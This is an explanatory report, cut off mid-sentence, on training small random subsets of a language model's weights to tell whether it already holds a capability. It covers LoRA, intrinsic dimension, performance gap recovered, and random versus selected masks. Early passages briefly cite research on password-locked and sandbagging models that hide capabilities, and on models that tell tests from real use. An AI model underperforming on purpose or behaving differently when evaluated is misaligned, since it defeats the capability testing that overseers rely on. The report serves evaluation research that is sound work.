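# Fine-tuning a small random subset of a pretrained model's parameters to measure what the model already knows

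## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning a small random subset of a language model's weights is a way to estimate how much of a task the model had learned before any training on that task. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and large models have billions of them. A researcher picks a few at random, sometimes as few as ten, and trains only those on examples of the task. The researcher then compares the model's score with the score it reaches when all of its weights are trained.

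The method is relevant to testing because an evaluator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it but does not use it. A capability is latent if the model does not show it by default but can after a small intervention. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one when judged by behaviour alone.

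Suppose the test concerns breaking into computer networks, and both models fail it. If the skill is latent in one of them, Donoway and colleagues argue, people with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If the skill is absent, adding it takes more data and computing power, and the amount needed is easier to predict. A company deciding whether to release the model, or let customers fine-tune it, would want to know which case it faces.

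Evaluators have missed capabilities before. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. The cause can be mundane. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Testing has also become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

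### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by or adds. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

Pretraining is the first large stage of training. The developer feeds the model a large amount of general text, and at every position the training program compares the model's prediction with what actually came next. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right continuation more probable. After many such steps, the weights together hold grammar, facts, some arithmetic and whatever else helped to predict the text, but a person can't read this knowledge directly from them.

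Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples for one task. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write this as updating the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. For GPT-3, that means 175 billion adjustments for each new task.

A frozen weight is one that the training program leaves at its pretrained value. It is still used to calculate every answer. If all but 100 of a model's billions of weights are frozen, the model still runs on all of them, but training can change its answers only by adjusting those 100. The number of weights left free is the budget. If a random number generator picks them without using any information about the task, the choice is called a random mask.

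Training only part of a model is an ordinary idea. Hu and colleagues describe it as the more general form of fine-tuning, and they compare methods that include training only the last two layers of GPT-2. Their comparisons also include BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs. In the smaller version of the language model RoBERTa, BitFit trains about 100,000 of the 125 million weights. Both methods choose weights by their place in the network, while a random mask chooses them by chance.

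### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out a capability the model already has, while teaching is training that gives the model a capability it lacked. Greenblatt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for prompts, using the task of translating single words from French to English. Prompting the model to imitate a professional translator brings out the skill if the model already has it, whereas including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the skill.

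The contrast between elicitation and teaching also applies to fine-tuning. Suppose a model's pretraining text included plenty of French, and the model tends to continue a French word with a French sentence. Training it on fifty French-English word pairs may be enough to elicit the English translations of thousands of other French words. If the pretraining text had no French, the same training would be teaching. The model might learn the fifty pairs and guess some words that look alike in the two languages, but it would need training pairs for the rest of the vocabulary.

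Most real tasks probably need some of both. A model might have the algebra for a physics problem but lack one of the physical laws. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on the same distinction, therefore frames the question as which mechanism predominates.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt that does not itself provide the skill. One successful prompt is therefore enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but many failed prompts do not show that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might work. Their definition excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out but prompting could not. In this report, "latent capability" includes them.

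With fine-tuning, the evaluator has to do less of this searching. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much it helps using password-locked models, which they had trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, it took a few hundred examples.

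A model's score can rise after training because the training taught it something new or because it brought out a skill the model already had. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training on one correct demonstration brought out the full performance of models that other researchers had deliberately made to underperform. The same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been handicapped, so an evaluator who took every rise as proof of a hidden skill would have raised false alarms. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much the training had to contribute, and one way to do this is to limit the number of weights it can change.

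### How small a budget of 100 weights is

Most people who fine-tune a large model with limited compute already train far fewer weights than the model has. They usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. The number of weights LoRA trains is a reference point for the subset sizes discussed here.

Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, rectangular tables of weights. One such matrix might take a list of 4,096 numbers and turn it into another list of 4,096 numbers, for which it needs 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA freezes this matrix, W₀, and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

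W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and the user sets it low. B starts out filled with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. Training then changes only the entries of A and B. (In practice a constant also scales the product, which does not affect the count.)

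The number of trainable weights for one matrix is therefore r × (m + n). At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gets 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable weights, about one for every 2,000 in the full matrix. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), it gets 65,536. Rank is a whole number, so 8,192 is the fewest trainable weights that can adapt this matrix when all of A and B is trained.

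Users normally apply LoRA to many matrices at once, so the total count includes the trainable parameters for every one of them. In the table, the figures for RoBERTa and for DeBERTa, another language model of the same period, come from Hu and colleagues. The LoRA count for GPT-3 comes from a later overview, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026).

| What LoRA adapts | All weights | Weights that LoRA trains | Compared with a budget of 100 |
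|---|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 1 | 16.8 million | 8,192 | 82 times |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 0.3 million | 3,000 times |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 0.8 million | 8,000 times |
| DeBERTa XXL | 1.5 billion | 4.7 million | 47,000 times |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 37.7 million | 377,000 times |

So 100 weights is far fewer than ordinary efficient fine-tuning trains. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for one matrix of this size has about 80 times as many, and a large model has many such matrices.

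Findings differ on how well LoRA performs compared with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found it equal or better on the models they tried. With LoRA, RoBERTa base averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 86.4 after full fine-tuning. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes LoRA as often falling short of full fine-tuning, though the model forgets less of what it learned in pretraining. Either way, training hundreds of thousands of weights or more could teach the model a good deal, so success on a task is weak evidence that the model had the skill beforehand.

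### Performance gap recovered

Raw scores are awkward to compare across tasks. Sixty per cent is a fine result on one test and close to guessing on another. The literature therefore expresses the result of restricted training as a share of what full fine-tuning achieves, under the name "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (restricted score − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

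The pretrained score is the model's score before any fine-tuning. The restricted score is its score after training with the limited budget. A value of 0 means the restricted training did not improve the score, and a value of 1 means it did as well as training every weight.

Suppose a pretrained model answers 40% of the questions in a test correctly, and full fine-tuning raises that to 80%, a gap of 40 points. If training just 100 randomly chosen weights of the original pretrained model raises its score to 60%, those weights have recovered half the gap. These numbers are made up but plausible. In 2025, Donoway and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half the gap.

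Performance gap recovered comes from work on a different problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a much stronger model, as people may one day have to do with systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which usually gave it a higher score than the small model. Performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between those two scores that the large model closed when trained on the small model's labels. With GPT-4 as the large model and a small model at the level of GPT-2, the share was typically about half on language tasks.

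This report adapts the measure from Burns and colleagues. The floor is the same model's score before fine-tuning, rather than the score of a smaller model, and the restriction is on the number of weights trained rather than the quality of the labels. Burns and colleagues described the top of the gap as "everything the strong model knows", but that may not hold here, because full fine-tuning on many examples may teach the model new skills as well as elicit those it already has. If it does, part of the gap is skill that the pretrained model never had, and training only a few weights might fail to recover that part however much the model knew.

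The share of the gap recovered does not show how large the gap is. If accuracy rises from 78% to 79% and full fine-tuning reaches 80%, the share is half, but on a test of 500 questions that rise is five more correct answers. The share can exceed 1, since restricted training occasionally beats full fine-tuning, as LoRA did on RoBERTa. The measure is invalid when the floor is above the ceiling, a case that *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes in the original setting.

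*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains random fractions of a model's trainable weights to tell apart models that look identical in ordinary tests. Its main measure divides the restricted score by the fully fine-tuned score without subtracting the starting score, though it also reports performance gap recovered. In the example above, this ratio would be 60/80, or 0.75, and a model with no fine-tuning would already get 0.5. The two measures nearly agree when the starting score is close to zero but can differ a good deal otherwise, so it matters which one a paper reports.

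The inference to be tested is that the pretrained model probably already had most of what the task needs if training a few dozen or a few thousand randomly chosen weights recovers most of the gap. So few weights leave little room for a new skill. If the gap closes only when far more weights can change, the training probably had to supply much of the skill.

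## 2018 to 2020: how few dimensions a task needs

Researchers first measured how few numbers training has to adjust by using small networks with no pretraining. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) set out to find how many parameters a task requires, as opposed to how many the network has. Some of their networks learned a task with a few hundred trainable numbers, and one did so with four. Since these networks had no pretraining, learning a task with few trainable numbers is not necessarily evidence of prior knowledge.

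### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues did not pick out individual weights to train. They let every weight move, but only in a small number of fixed combinations. If a network has D weights, written as one long list θ, the method computes them as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of the network's D starting weights, and z is a short list of d trainable numbers. P is a matrix with D rows and d columns that converts z into a change for each weight. The researchers draw θ₀ and P at random and then keep them fixed. Training adjusts only z, which starts at zero, so the network begins at θ₀.

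Each column of P is a direction in which all the weights move together, and the matching entry of z sets how far they move. Training can therefore reach only a random subspace of dimension d. To find a task's intrinsic dimension, Li and colleagues retrained the network with longer and longer z until it reached 90% of the performance it achieves when every weight is trained freely.

They illustrate the idea with an artificial problem that has 1,000 weights. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten conditions, ten random directions are enough to find a solution, and in the experiment solutions first appeared at exactly ten directions (d = 10). Moving from one solution along the other 990 dimensions leads to more solutions.

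Real tasks have no such clean threshold, and the choice of 90% was a practical one. When Li and colleagues required 100% of full performance, the measured dimension varied widely. It could be nearly D if the fully trained network was very well tuned, or much lower if restricting the weights happened to improve performance slightly. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for allowing some tolerance. It defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under that definition, any solution set of finite extent has an intrinsic dimension of D, the maximum, because a plane of lower dimension always has some chance of missing the set.

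### What networks learned without pretraining

Li and colleagues' best-known result is on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, had 199,210 weights and passed the 90% mark at about 750 dimensions. LeNet, a small convolutional network that applies the same filters across the whole image, needed about 290. The table gives these and other results from their paper.

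| Task | Network | Weights | Dimensions for 90% | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| MNIST digits | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
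| Playing Atari Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |

The starting weights were random, so they held no information about digits or pendulums. A network can therefore learn an easy task from random weights with few trainable numbers. If a pretrained model learns to sort digits with 750 trainable numbers, the likely explanation may be that digits are easy. An evaluator would need to try the same number on an untrained network before crediting the pretraining.

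Expressing the budget as a percentage makes this mistake easier to make. Li and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment on 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise. The extra weights mostly added redundancy. On an easy task, the same few hundred dimensions therefore become a smaller fraction of the weights as the network grows, whether or not the network has learned anything relevant.

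A network can also have a head start that comes from its design. LeNet's filters look at small patches of an image, which suits pictures, where neighbouring pixels belong together. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, since it treats all pixel positions alike. LeNet went from 290 to 1,400. (A summary table in the same paper lists 650 for the scrambled case, so the size of the rise is uncertain.)

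The experiment with random labels gives some support to the inference from small budgets. Li and colleagues assigned the digit labels at random, so the network could only memorise them. Reaching 90% accuracy took 190,000 dimensions with the 50,000 training images, or 3.8 trainable numbers per label, and 90,000 dimensions with 5,000 images, or 18 per label. A network with a few hundred trainable numbers has far too few to memorise a dataset of that size. If it performs well, it must be using some regularity in the data. The network may have captured that regularity before training, or the regularity may have been simple enough to learn during training.

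The result also depends on the fully trained network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet (a deeper convolutional design) reached 90% of LeNet's accuracy with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions. To reach 90% of its own, much higher accuracy, it needed 20,000 to 50,000. An intrinsic dimension is therefore hard to interpret without the target accuracy.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the same method to pretrained models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, so setting z to zero gives the original model. They wanted to explain why fine-tuning works when a model has hundreds of millions of weights and the task has only a few thousand examples.

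For RoBERTa-large and 1,000 dimensions, the random table P would take up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which has much the same effect as multiplying by a large random table but doesn't require storing one. In one version of the method, they also used some of the dimensions as scaling numbers, one for each layer, which let training concentrate the change in the layers where it helped most.

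They measured two tasks closely. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. QQP is the same task with pairs of questions, and has about 363,000 examples. They trained each model 100 times on each task, varying the number of dimensions from 10 to 10,000.

| Model | MRPC, with layer scaling | MRPC, without | QQP, with layer scaling | QQP, without |
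|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large reached 90% of its full MRPC score with 207 trainable numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte. QQP has about a hundred times as many examples as MRPC but needed fewer than four times as many trainable numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues regard these values as upper limits because searching along random directions is crude.

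The 90% mark is less demanding than it sounds because it ignores the score before training. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the mark is 76.5%. On a test where two-thirds of the items have the same answer, a model can score about 67% by always giving that answer, so reaching 76.5% covers only about half of the gap between 67% and 85%.

An experiment that varied the amount of pretraining but kept the model's design fixed gives better evidence that pretraining matters. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although pretraining did not include those tasks' datasets. Easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had lower dimensions throughout than ANLI, a set of reasoning problems written to be hard for such models. The researchers also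 recomputed the 90% mark at each measurement by fully fine-tuning the current model. Models with lower dimensions tended to score higher after fine-tuning, so the mark generally rose while the number of dimensions needed to reach it fell. The ease of the tasks alone cannot explain this, because the tasks did not change.

Across a range of published models, including BERT, T5 and XLNet, larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions for MRPC. Li and colleagues had found that size made almost no difference for MNIST networks without pretraining. One explanation is that a larger model learns more during pretraining and so has less left to learn, which fits the idea of latent capability. The comparison is loose, though, because the models also differed in their training data and methods. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that the proper experiment, pretraining one design at many sizes, was beyond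 their computing budget.

### The link to generalisation

Aghajanyan and colleagues also connect intrinsic dimension to a limit on how badly a model can do on new examples. With m training examples and d trainable numbers, the limit has the form

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

where O(...) stands for a term that grows in proportion to the expression inside it. The proof treats the trained model as a compressed file. Once the pretrained weights and the random seed are fixed, the d entries of z determine everything else. If each entry can take r different values, training can produce at most r to the power d different models. When that number is small compared with the amount of data, it is unlikely that one of them fits thousands of examples by luck.

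For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. Replacing the 207 with all 355 million weights gives about 310, which is useless as a limit on an error rate because error rates can't exceed 1. The limit applies only to models trained inside the subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space.

The limit does not distinguish elicitation from teaching. For Li and colleagues' MNIST network, which had no prior knowledge to elicit, the same expression is about 0.12 with 750 dimensions and 50,000 images, lower than for RoBERTa. A small d is a reason to expect that what the model learned will carry over to new examples, whether it learned it during pretraining or fine-tuning.

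### A random subspace is not a random mask

The 2018 and 2020 experiments trained random combinations of weights, while the method this report covers trains randomly chosen individual weights. The difference is easiest to see in a network with three weights, which start at (2, −1, 0.5), and one trainable number, z.

In a random subspace, z multiplies a random direction, for example (0.6, −0.64, 0.48). If training sets z to 0.5, the weights become (2.3, −1.32, 0.74). All three weights always change together, in proportions fixed before training began.

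A random mask might select only the second weight for training. If training again sets z to 0.5, the weights become (2, −0.5, 0.5). Training is free to change the second weight but no others. In the formula θ = θ₀ + Pz, each column of P then contains a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that restricting P to zeros and ones turns their problem into training a sparse set of weights.

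Training along random directions and training randomly chosen weights may require different budgets. In the artificial problem with ten groups of a hundred weights, ten random directions almost surely suffice, because every direction touches every group. Ten randomly chosen weights suffice only if exactly one falls in each group, which happens about once in 2,600 draws. Fifty random weights have about a 95% chance of including at least one from each group. A random mask therefore needs roughly five times the budget for this problem, though the ratio for a real language model could be quite different. Li and colleagues chose randomly oriented directions partly to avoid cases like this, where the solutions depend on particular weights and a search limited to a few individual weights may miss them.

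Subspaces and masks also differ in how much they change each weight. Li and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1, so raising one entry of z by 1 in their MNIST network moves a typical weight by only about 0.002. With a mask, the same increase changes a single weight by 1, so training may need different settings. The figure of 207 for RoBERTa-large is a result about subspaces and does not show that 207 randomly chosen weights would do as well.

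### Predicting the dimension instead of searching for it

Finding an intrinsic dimension by trial means training the model dozens of times. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, tried to predict it from the shape of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Near a good solution, the loss behaves roughly like a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Let λᵢ be the steepness in direction i, and Δᵢ the distance from the starting weights to the solution along that direction. For a given d, their rule first finds the number κ that satisfies

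d = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

and then predicts how far the loss will remain above its minimum:

remaining excess = ½ Σ [κλᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)] Δᵢ²

The predicted dimension is the smallest d that brings this excess within the tolerance. Each term in the first sum is close to 1 for directions much steeper than κ and close to 0 for much flatter ones, so κ acts as a soft cut-off between the two. If 128 directions are equally steep and all the others are flat, the excess is proportional to 1 − d/128, and removing nine-tenths of it takes 115.2 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues tested a bowl of this kind and found that half of the random subspaces succeeded at about 114 dimensions, whether there were 1,024 weights or 16,384.

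Under this rule, pretraining could lower the dimension by bringing the weights close to a solution along the steep directions, so that little correction remains. Direction matters as well as distance. With the steepness and total distance held fixed, turning the path towards the steepest direction changed the required dimension by a factor of up to 37. A closer start does not always lower the dimension. When Cheng and colleagues started three small networks from briefly trained weights instead of random ones, the dimension fell for two but rose from 431 to 744 for the third.

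The predictions were within 1% of the observed dimension on bowls measured from those small networks. That match is impressive, but it only shows that the rule works for the bowl approximation. In actual training, their smallest convolutional image-recognition network needed 3,072 or 6,144 dimensions, depending on the kind of random table, to reach its target in half of the runs. The bowl calculation had given about 435. The two tests used different criteria for success, so this difference doesn't directly refute the rule. The rule also needs an estimate of where the solution lies, which usually requires training the model or a similar one, at least briefly.

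The same paper has one experiment on a pretrained language model. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned bert-tiny, which has about 4.4 million weights, on 8,000 examples from SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They kept the embeddings, the tables that turn words into lists of numbers, at their pretrained values, which left 413,314 weights that could move within the random subspace. Half of the runs reached a training loss within 0.05 of full fine-tuning's at 1,792 dimensions (0.43% of 413,314) with one kind of random table and at 2,560 (0.62%) with another. The experiment did not involve the prediction rule.

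Two tiny image networks trained from scratch had needed 14% to 32%, but Cheng and colleagues caution that pretraining may not explain the difference from bert-tiny, because almost everything else differed too, including the task and the success criterion. In another of their experiments, a small vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, needed only 0.02% to 0.03% of its 1.8 million weights on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, which further weakens the comparison. Its target was easy to reach, though, because the fully trained version that set it had an accuracy of only 36%. When the researchers later trained the full version of ResNet-18, a larger image network, better than before, none of the dimension counts they had originally tried could reach the new target. The choice of training algorithm also affected the number of dimensions required, doubling it in one case.

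Cheng and colleagues warn against generalising from one small pretrained model and one task to large language models without further experiments. GPT-3 has about 40,000 times as many weights as bert-tiny. The original method may also work poorly at that scale. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) describes random projections across all the weights as hard to optimise in larger models and measures intrinsic dimension with LoRA instead. Its measurements therefore depend on where LoRA places its matrices as well as on the task.

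## 2023 and 2024: whether it matters which weights are trained

A random mask is a good test of what a model already knows only if it makes little difference which weights are trained. If a task depends on a few particular weights, a small random mask will probably miss them, however much the model knows. In 2023 and 2024, several groups compared training randomly chosen weights with training carefully chosen ones.

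### Why researchers expected selection to win

One reason was the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a network with random starting weights contains a smaller network that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. Finding it usually means training the full network, removing connections and repeating. Other researchers then looked for these smaller networks, called "winning tickets", in pretrained language models. If only a few subsets of weights are winning tickets, a random mask is unlikely to select one.

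Another reason comes from gradients. A weight's gradient, g, is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If training moves each weight in a mask by η times its gradient, in the direction that reduces the loss, the loss falls by about

η × (sum of g² over the weights in the mask)

For a fixed number of weights and a fixed η, choosing the weights with the largest gradients gives the largest immediate fall in the loss. But this describes only the first step of training, and a larger η can make up for the smaller gradients of a random mask.

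Researchers have used several rules for choosing the weights:

- BitFit trains only the bias terms.
- Gradient rules train the weights with the largest gradients on a sample of task data.
- Fisher information rules estimate how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions and train the most influential ones.
- Magnitude rules look only at the pretrained values and usually train the weights closest to zero.
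- Diff pruning fine-tunes the whole model first, keeps the weights that changed most and returns the others to their pretrained values.

The gradient and Fisher rules often pick the same weights. The usual estimate of Fisher information for a weight θ, from N examples, is

F = (1/N) Σ (∂ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / ∂θ)²

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer yᵢ for input xᵢ. This is the average squared gradient, so ranking weights by F is the same as ranking them by their squared gradients on the task.

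### Random masks against selected ones

Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared most of these rules with random choice. They used RoBERTa base and four tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), finding names in news text (CoNLL-2003) and sorting questions by type (TREC-6). Each mask contained roughly 100,000 weights, or 0.08% of the model, which is about as many as BitFit trains. This count excludes the task-specific output layer, which they trained on the frozen model before fine-tuning.

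They also searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, separately for each method and task. On SST-2, the best rate for a random mask was 70 times the best rate for a mask chosen by gradients, so comparing them at the same rate would probably have put one at a disadvantage. The table gives the scores in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CoNLL-2003 | QNLI | SST-2 | TREC-6 | Average |
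|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 92.2 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 94.3 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 93.5 |
| Combined gradient rule | 90.8 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 93.1 |
| Diff pruning, then retraining | 91.1 | 90.6 | 93.9 | 97.0 | 93.1 |
| Random mask | 90.9 | 90.5 | 93.4 | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| Largest gradients on the task | 90.7 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| BitFit | 90.8 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 92.7 |

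The combined rule favours weights with large gradients on the task and small gradients on general text. It outperformed the other selection rules, but beat random selection by only 0.15 points on average. Only full fine-tuning and LoRA beat the random mask by a statistically significant margin. Ploner and Akbik conclude that elaborate selection improves results marginally at best.

The combined rule beat random choice by 0.9 points on SST-2 and 0.5 on QNLI but lost by 0.8 on TREC-6. Without TREC-6, its average lead would have been about 0.45 points, still small compared with the 1.3 points that separate the random mask from full fine-tuning.

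A likely explanation is that many different subsets can work. Stahlberg, Lichtarge and Kumar (2024), in *Dynamic Subset Tuning*, found some evidence for this using a method that searches during training for good weights to update. When they repeated the training with the same settings, the selected subsets usually shared fewer than half their weights. Subsets chosen by different rules overlapped very little. If only one set of weights worked for the task, the subsets should have overlapped more.

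### What the training did to other abilities

Ploner and Akbik also tested whether training a model on one task made it worse at learning another. After the first task, they fully fine-tuned the model on a second one and compared the result with fine-tuning the original pretrained model on that second task. Scores on the second task were 0.2 points lower after full fine-tuning on the first, 0.3 lower after BitFit, and 0.5 lower after using either a random mask or a mask chosen by task gradients. These losses are small, but they are evidence against the idea that changing fewer weights protects the rest of the model.

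A test of general language ability showed larger losses. Ploner and Akbik froze each fine-tuned model and trained a small network on top of it to guess hidden words. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 5.8 points after full fine-tuning and 6.8 after training a random subset of the weights. It fell by 11.6 points after training the weights with the largest task gradients, and by 12.0 after BitFit.

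Their explanation is that when only a few weights can change, each has to change more. This can't be the full explanation, because the random and selected masks were about the same size. Weights with large gradients may also matter to many of the model's other abilities, so that changing them does wider damage. Whatever the cause, training only a few weights doesn't limit how much the model changes.

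### Larger models

Ploner and Akbik's main comparison used only RoBERTa base, and they warn that the findings may not carry over to large models. In *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, Su, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already noticed that the differences between popular efficient fine-tuning methods shrank as models grew. To find out why, they built a method that can train any number of weights in any position, which let them vary number and placement separately. Placement affected performance less in larger models.

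Su and colleagues also looked at two thresholds, the number of trainable weights needed to beat random guessing and the number needed to perform about as well as full fine-tuning. The number needed to match full fine-tuning fell as models grew. This resembles Aghajanyan and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models tend to need fewer random directions. The number needed to beat guessing was similar across tasks.

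The number of weights needed to beat guessing is therefore probably a poor measure of latent capability. Models presumably know more about some tasks than others, so the number should differ between tasks if it reflected that knowledge. Training only a few weights may mainly teach the model to reply with one of the permitted answers, which is much the same job in every classification task. The number needed to match full fine-tuning looks more useful, but there are at least two possible explanations for why it falls as models get larger. A larger model may know more, or it may have more weights that would work equally well.

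As with the MNIST networks, percentages can be misleading. Stahlberg and colleagues trained selected subsets of the weights in five sizes of T5, a Google language model. When they trained at least 0.01% of the weights, every size except the smallest performed within 3% of full fine-tuning. But 0.01% is about 7,700 of the smallest model's 77 million weights and 1.1 million of the largest model's 11 billion. Stahlberg and colleagues suggest that performance depends mainly on the absolute number of trained weights.

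### Smaller budgets

Random masks do worse than the best selected masks when very few weights are trained. In a follow-up experiment, Ploner and Akbik trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with 279 million weights, to find names in English text. When they trained 0.1% of the weights, or about 279,000, a random mask scored 90.0 and the best selected mask scored 89.9. When they trained 0.01%, or about 28,000, the random mask scored 85.9 and the best selected mask scored 88.7.

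The smaller random mask also harmed the model's German much more than the combined gradient rule did. Ploner and Akbik took the models that had 0.01% of their weights trained on English and trained only a new output layer to find names in German. The random mask scored 31.5 and the combined gradient rule scored 78.1. Full fine-tuning on German removed most of the difference, raising the scores to 85.0 and 86.6, compared with 87.2 for a model that had skipped the English training. Ploner and Akbik call these transfer results inconsistent and draw no firm conclusion from them because they tried only one similar and one dissimilar second task.

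A higher learning rate might have reduced the random masks' disadvantage. In the RoBERTa experiments, the smallest random masks did best at the highest rate that Ploner and Akbik tried.

Stahlberg and colleagues changed an even smaller share of the weights. Their method calculates an update for every weight at each training step, then keeps only the changes that score highest under a selection rule and resets all the other weights to their pretrained values. The finished model differs from the original in a fixed number of weights, but which weights are selected can change throughout training.

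The test used German–English translation with Gecko, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic translation score. When 0.01% of the weights were trained, choosing them at random scored 73.9 and the best selection rule scored 74.2. With 0.0001%, or one weight in a million, the scores were 71.5 and 73.8.

A difference of 2.4 points is large here, since full fine-tuning raised Gecko's score on a separate test set by only 2.0 points, from 71.4 to 73.4. Selecting 0.0001% of the weights to train brought it to 73.1, a performance gap recovered of about 0.84. Stahlberg and colleagues compared random masks with selection only on their development set, so the exact share a random mask would recover on the test set is unknown, though it is probably much lower.

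Most of the advantage came from changing the selection during training. When Stahlberg and colleagues chose the subset at the first step and kept it fixed, the score at the smallest budget fell to between 71.4 and 72.6, depending on how they spread the weights across the model. The low end of that range is no better than random choice, so choosing a good subset at the start is evidently hard, even with gradients from the task.

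### The case for choosing weights by relative size

The strongest evidence against random choice at ordinary budgets comes from Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*. They argue that a weight's gradient should be judged against its current value, because the same change makes more difference to a small weight than to a large one. GEM scores each weight by

|gradient / weight|

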